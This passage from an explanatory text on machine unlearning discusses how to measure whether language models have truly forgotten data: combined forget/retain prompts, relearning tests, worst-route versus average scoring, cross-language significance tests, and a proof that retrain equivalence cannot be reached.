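A model can also seem to have forgotten because unlearning has damaged it. Benchmarks usually check for this with separate questions about the retain set, but some real questions involve both knowledge to be forgotten and knowledge to be kept. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question is harmless, but it concerns a toxin that a developer might want a model to know less about.

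Hu and colleagues' benchmark, BLUR, includes a simple version of this problem, in which a prompt combines a forget-set question with a retain-set question, such as one about what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and one about the name of a kingdom in another fantasy series. They then measure how much of the original model's answer to the retain question appears in the unlearned model's reply. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the score was 0.31 for the retain question alone and 0.14 when they combined it with a forget question. After NPO on RWKU's famous people, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.05.

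These results show that an unlearned model may give worse answers to questions it should still be able to handle, not that forgotten facts come back. Even that is uncertain, because there is no matching score for the original model, whose answers could also change when a prompt combines two questions. In one published example, the original model explained a theorem differently in the combined prompt. Unlearning probably caused some of the drop, though, since the combined Harry Potter prompts made the unlearned models' text less fluent but barely affected the original's.

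Another harmless change had a large effect on only one of the methods in the published results. Hu and colleagues replaced wrong options in general multiple-choice questions with terms from the WMDP forget set. The right answers stayed the same, but accuracy after RMU fell from 61% to 50%. With the other methods, it changed by 2 points or less. RMU seems to have made the model answer less accurately when certain words appear, even where they are irrelevant.

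BLUR also tests whether further training restores forgotten knowledge. After NPO, the model's answers about Harry Potter had an overlap of 0.28 with the original answers. Training on a related passage that didn't contain the answers raised this to 0.49, while training on meaningless filler text left it at 0.29. This difference is better evidence of suppression, although some of the increase could come from the model writing more fluently about the subject.

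Comparisons between unlearning methods can mislead when one method removes more than another. Suppose one method leaves 40% of the facts available through direct questions and 45% through questions in Turkish, while another leaves 5% and 20%. The first has the smaller gap between languages, but only because it removed so little. Skow and colleagues avoided this problem by first matching the methods on how much they left available through direct questions.

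### Average or worst route?

An average over several routes can hide one that still recovers most of the facts. Suppose two methods each try to remove 100 facts that nobody could guess, and the table shows the share that can still be recovered through each route.

| Route | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 20% | 2% |
| Reworded question | 20% | 2% |
| Two-hop question | 20% | 3% |
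| Question in Turkish | 20% | 90% |
| Long reasoning | 20% | 3% |
| Average | 20% | 20% |
| Worst route | 20% | 90% |

The averages are the same, but anyone who asks Method B's model in Turkish can get 90 of the facts. A tester could halve Method B's average to 10% by adding five routes that yield nothing, which wouldn't make the model any safer. For privacy or dangerous knowledge, the result on the worst route is therefore more relevant than the average.

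Even the worst route can understate the problem, because people can try more than one. With Method A, the five routes might all yield the same 20 facts, or each might yield a different 20, which would expose all 100. If $A_r$ is the share of facts that route $r$ yields, the share available through at least one route satisfies

$$\max_r A_r \;\le\; A_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_r A_r\Big)$$

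To find $A_{\text{any}}$, a tester has to follow each fact across all the routes, much as Hwang and colleagues did with languages.

The worst route's score tends to overstate how much that route recovers, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. If 20 routes each really yield 10% of the facts and the tester asks 50 questions per route, the highest score will typically be around 18% by chance. The tester should therefore retest the worst route with new questions before reporting its score. If answers can be guessed, the retain-only model should also get as many attempts as the unlearned model, since more attempts produce more lucky guesses.

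### What a significance test shows

Lizzo and Heck argue in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* that success on one fixed set of questions is weak evidence of privacy. They tested models on a translated version of TOFU. Bilingual reviewers accepted 93% to 99% of a sample of the translations, depending on the language. Lizzo and Heck made the models forget 20 fictional authors in one language, then used TOFU's statistical test in several languages to compare them with a model trained only on the retained data.

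The test takes the truth ratio for every question about the forgotten authors and finds the largest gap $D$ between the two models' cumulative distributions. With $n$ questions per model, the chance of a gap at least that large if the distributions were really the same is roughly

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

A model passes if $p$ is above 0.1. The table shows results for Llama 3 after unlearning in English. The last two columns are estimates from this formula, assuming each test used all 400 questions about the 20 authors.

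| Test language | $p$ before | $p$ after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | $2 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.257 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Spanish | $4 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.197 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Italian | $9 \times 10^{-17}$ | 0.249 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Hindi, Latin alphabet | $8 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.174 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Hindi, usual script | $8 \times 10^{-17}$ | 0.040 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The model passed in every language except Hindi in its usual script, where the estimated gap had still shrunk by about two thirds and was only slightly larger than in the languages where the model passed. After unlearning in Hindi, the model passed in Hindi, but clearer differences remained in English ($p$ = 0.002) and Italian ($p$ < 0.000001). In Italian, the gap had only fallen from about 0.31 to 0.19.

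A failed test shows only that the unlearned model differs detectably from the retain-only model, not that anyone extracted a fact. The difference could also come from damage, and the model's general score in Hindi did fall from 0.41 to 0.28. In English, plain gradient ascent reduced Llama's general score to zero, and the model still failed the test, with an even lower $p$ than before unlearning. The test has an advantage here over those that only count correct answers, which the ruined model would have passed.

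Passing doesn't prove equivalence either, because small tests miss real differences. A gap of 0.15 would fail the test with 400 questions but easily pass with 40. Lizzo and Heck acknowledge that no test of this kind can certify deletion. They want developers to report which routes they have tried, from the original questions, to rewordings and translations, to deliberate attempts to extract the knowledge. Their own cross-language results come from one unlearning method and fictional facts.

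### When a method can't match a retrained model

Some methods can't reliably achieve equivalence at all. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, proved this for simple linear models that learn in stages. Suppose one model trains on dataset A and then B, while another trains on B and then A. Their weights end up slightly different. Gradient ascent then changes each model's weights $\theta$ at every step by

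$$\frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top(X\theta - y)$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the inputs and answers of the $k$ forget-set examples and $\eta$ is the step size. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels $y$, so after $t$ steps the difference between their weights is

$$\Delta_t = \Big(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\Big)^{t}\Delta_0$$

The part of the difference between the two models that affects predictions on the forget set grows exponentially. If it grows by 10% per step, a difference of 0.01 becomes 1.17 after 50 steps. Once the two models are far enough apart, they can't both be close to the same retrained model. Comparing each with its own retrained model, trained in the matching order, wouldn't help for long, because those retrained models stay a fixed distance apart while the two models keep moving apart.

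The proof covers only gradient ascent on linear models and does not rule out success in the first few steps. Yu and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied gradient ascent, NPO or a simplified version of it. The models soon diverged from one another. For two of the larger models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the training order. The forget set contained polite refusals rather than facts, so the results may not carry over fully to factual knowledge.

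The argument applies to methods that use only the forget set and don't account for the training history. Most of the better methods also train on retained data, so the result doesn't rule out that they could match a retain-only model. That model is still useful for measuring what unlearning has achieved, even when a method isn't guaranteed to match it.

Training order also affected how far forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two wordings of the same answer to each of 40 prompts, then made it unlearn one of them. The remaining wording survived in four of the six training orders and became much less likely in the other two. A method that removes every wording of a fact from one model could therefore leave some wordings intact in another model trained on the same data in a different order.

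Unlearning was almost always slowest when the model had only just learned the material. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, gradient ascent lowered the log probability of the unwanted refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first and by 2.9 when it had learned them last. Experiments on TOFU usually teach a model facts about fictional authors and then immediately unlearn some of them. If facts behave like these refusals, such experiments may be a poor guide to unlearning facts about real people, which a model learned much earlier in training.
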